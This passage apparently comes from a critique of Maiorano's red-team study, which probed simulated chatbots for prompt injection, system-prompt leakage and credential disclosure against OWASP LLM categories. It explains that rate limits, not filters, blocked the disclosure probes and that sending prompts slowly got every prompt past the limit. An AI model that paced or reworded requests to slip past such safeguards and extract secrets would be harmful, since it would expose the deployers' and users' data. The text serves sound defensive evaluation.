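| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Disclosure fell to zero in the table for the target with only usage limits, but this does not show that usage limits are a complete defence, because the target had nothing that could recognise or remove a secret. The disclosure probes needed several requests in a row, and the limit on requests per second cut them off before the target leaked anything. Prompt injection and system prompt leakage also fell to zero on this target, although it had no filter for either, because the probes shared a connection and some arrived after the limit had been reached.

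Maiorano explains this effect clearly and calls it a cross-cut. However, one sentence in the discussion wrongly describes a company with only a phrase filter as "coincidentally covered" against LLM02. All nine disclosure findings remained on the target with the phrase filter, and the coincidental coverage occurred on the target with usage limits.

In another experiment, Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit. The target with usage limits blocked none of them and none of 300 paraphrases. The target with every defence also blocked none of the 12 disclosure prompts in this set. However, the experiment counted only refusals, so it did not measure this target's main protection against disclosure, which was to delete secrets from its replies.

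"Covers LLM02" therefore meant only that a simulated chatbot did not reveal an invented credential in response to three probes sent in quick succession. The probes did not test whether a model would reproduce memorised text, whether a search would respect patients' permissions, or whether anyone could infer who was in the training data. The phrase is even more misleading under the broader 2026 definition, because the probes tested only replies.

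A crosswalk between taxonomies could spread the mistake to other frameworks. If a supplier entered "LLM02: covered" and software copied the result to every linked category, a limit on requests per second could be recorded as evidence of proper access control in a framework that the study never mentioned. The supplier should instead report what the probes tried to obtain, which defence stopped them, and how fast they were sent. The speed matters because, as Maiorano warns, a company that later removes the rate limit for its heaviest users could bring the leak back without noticing.
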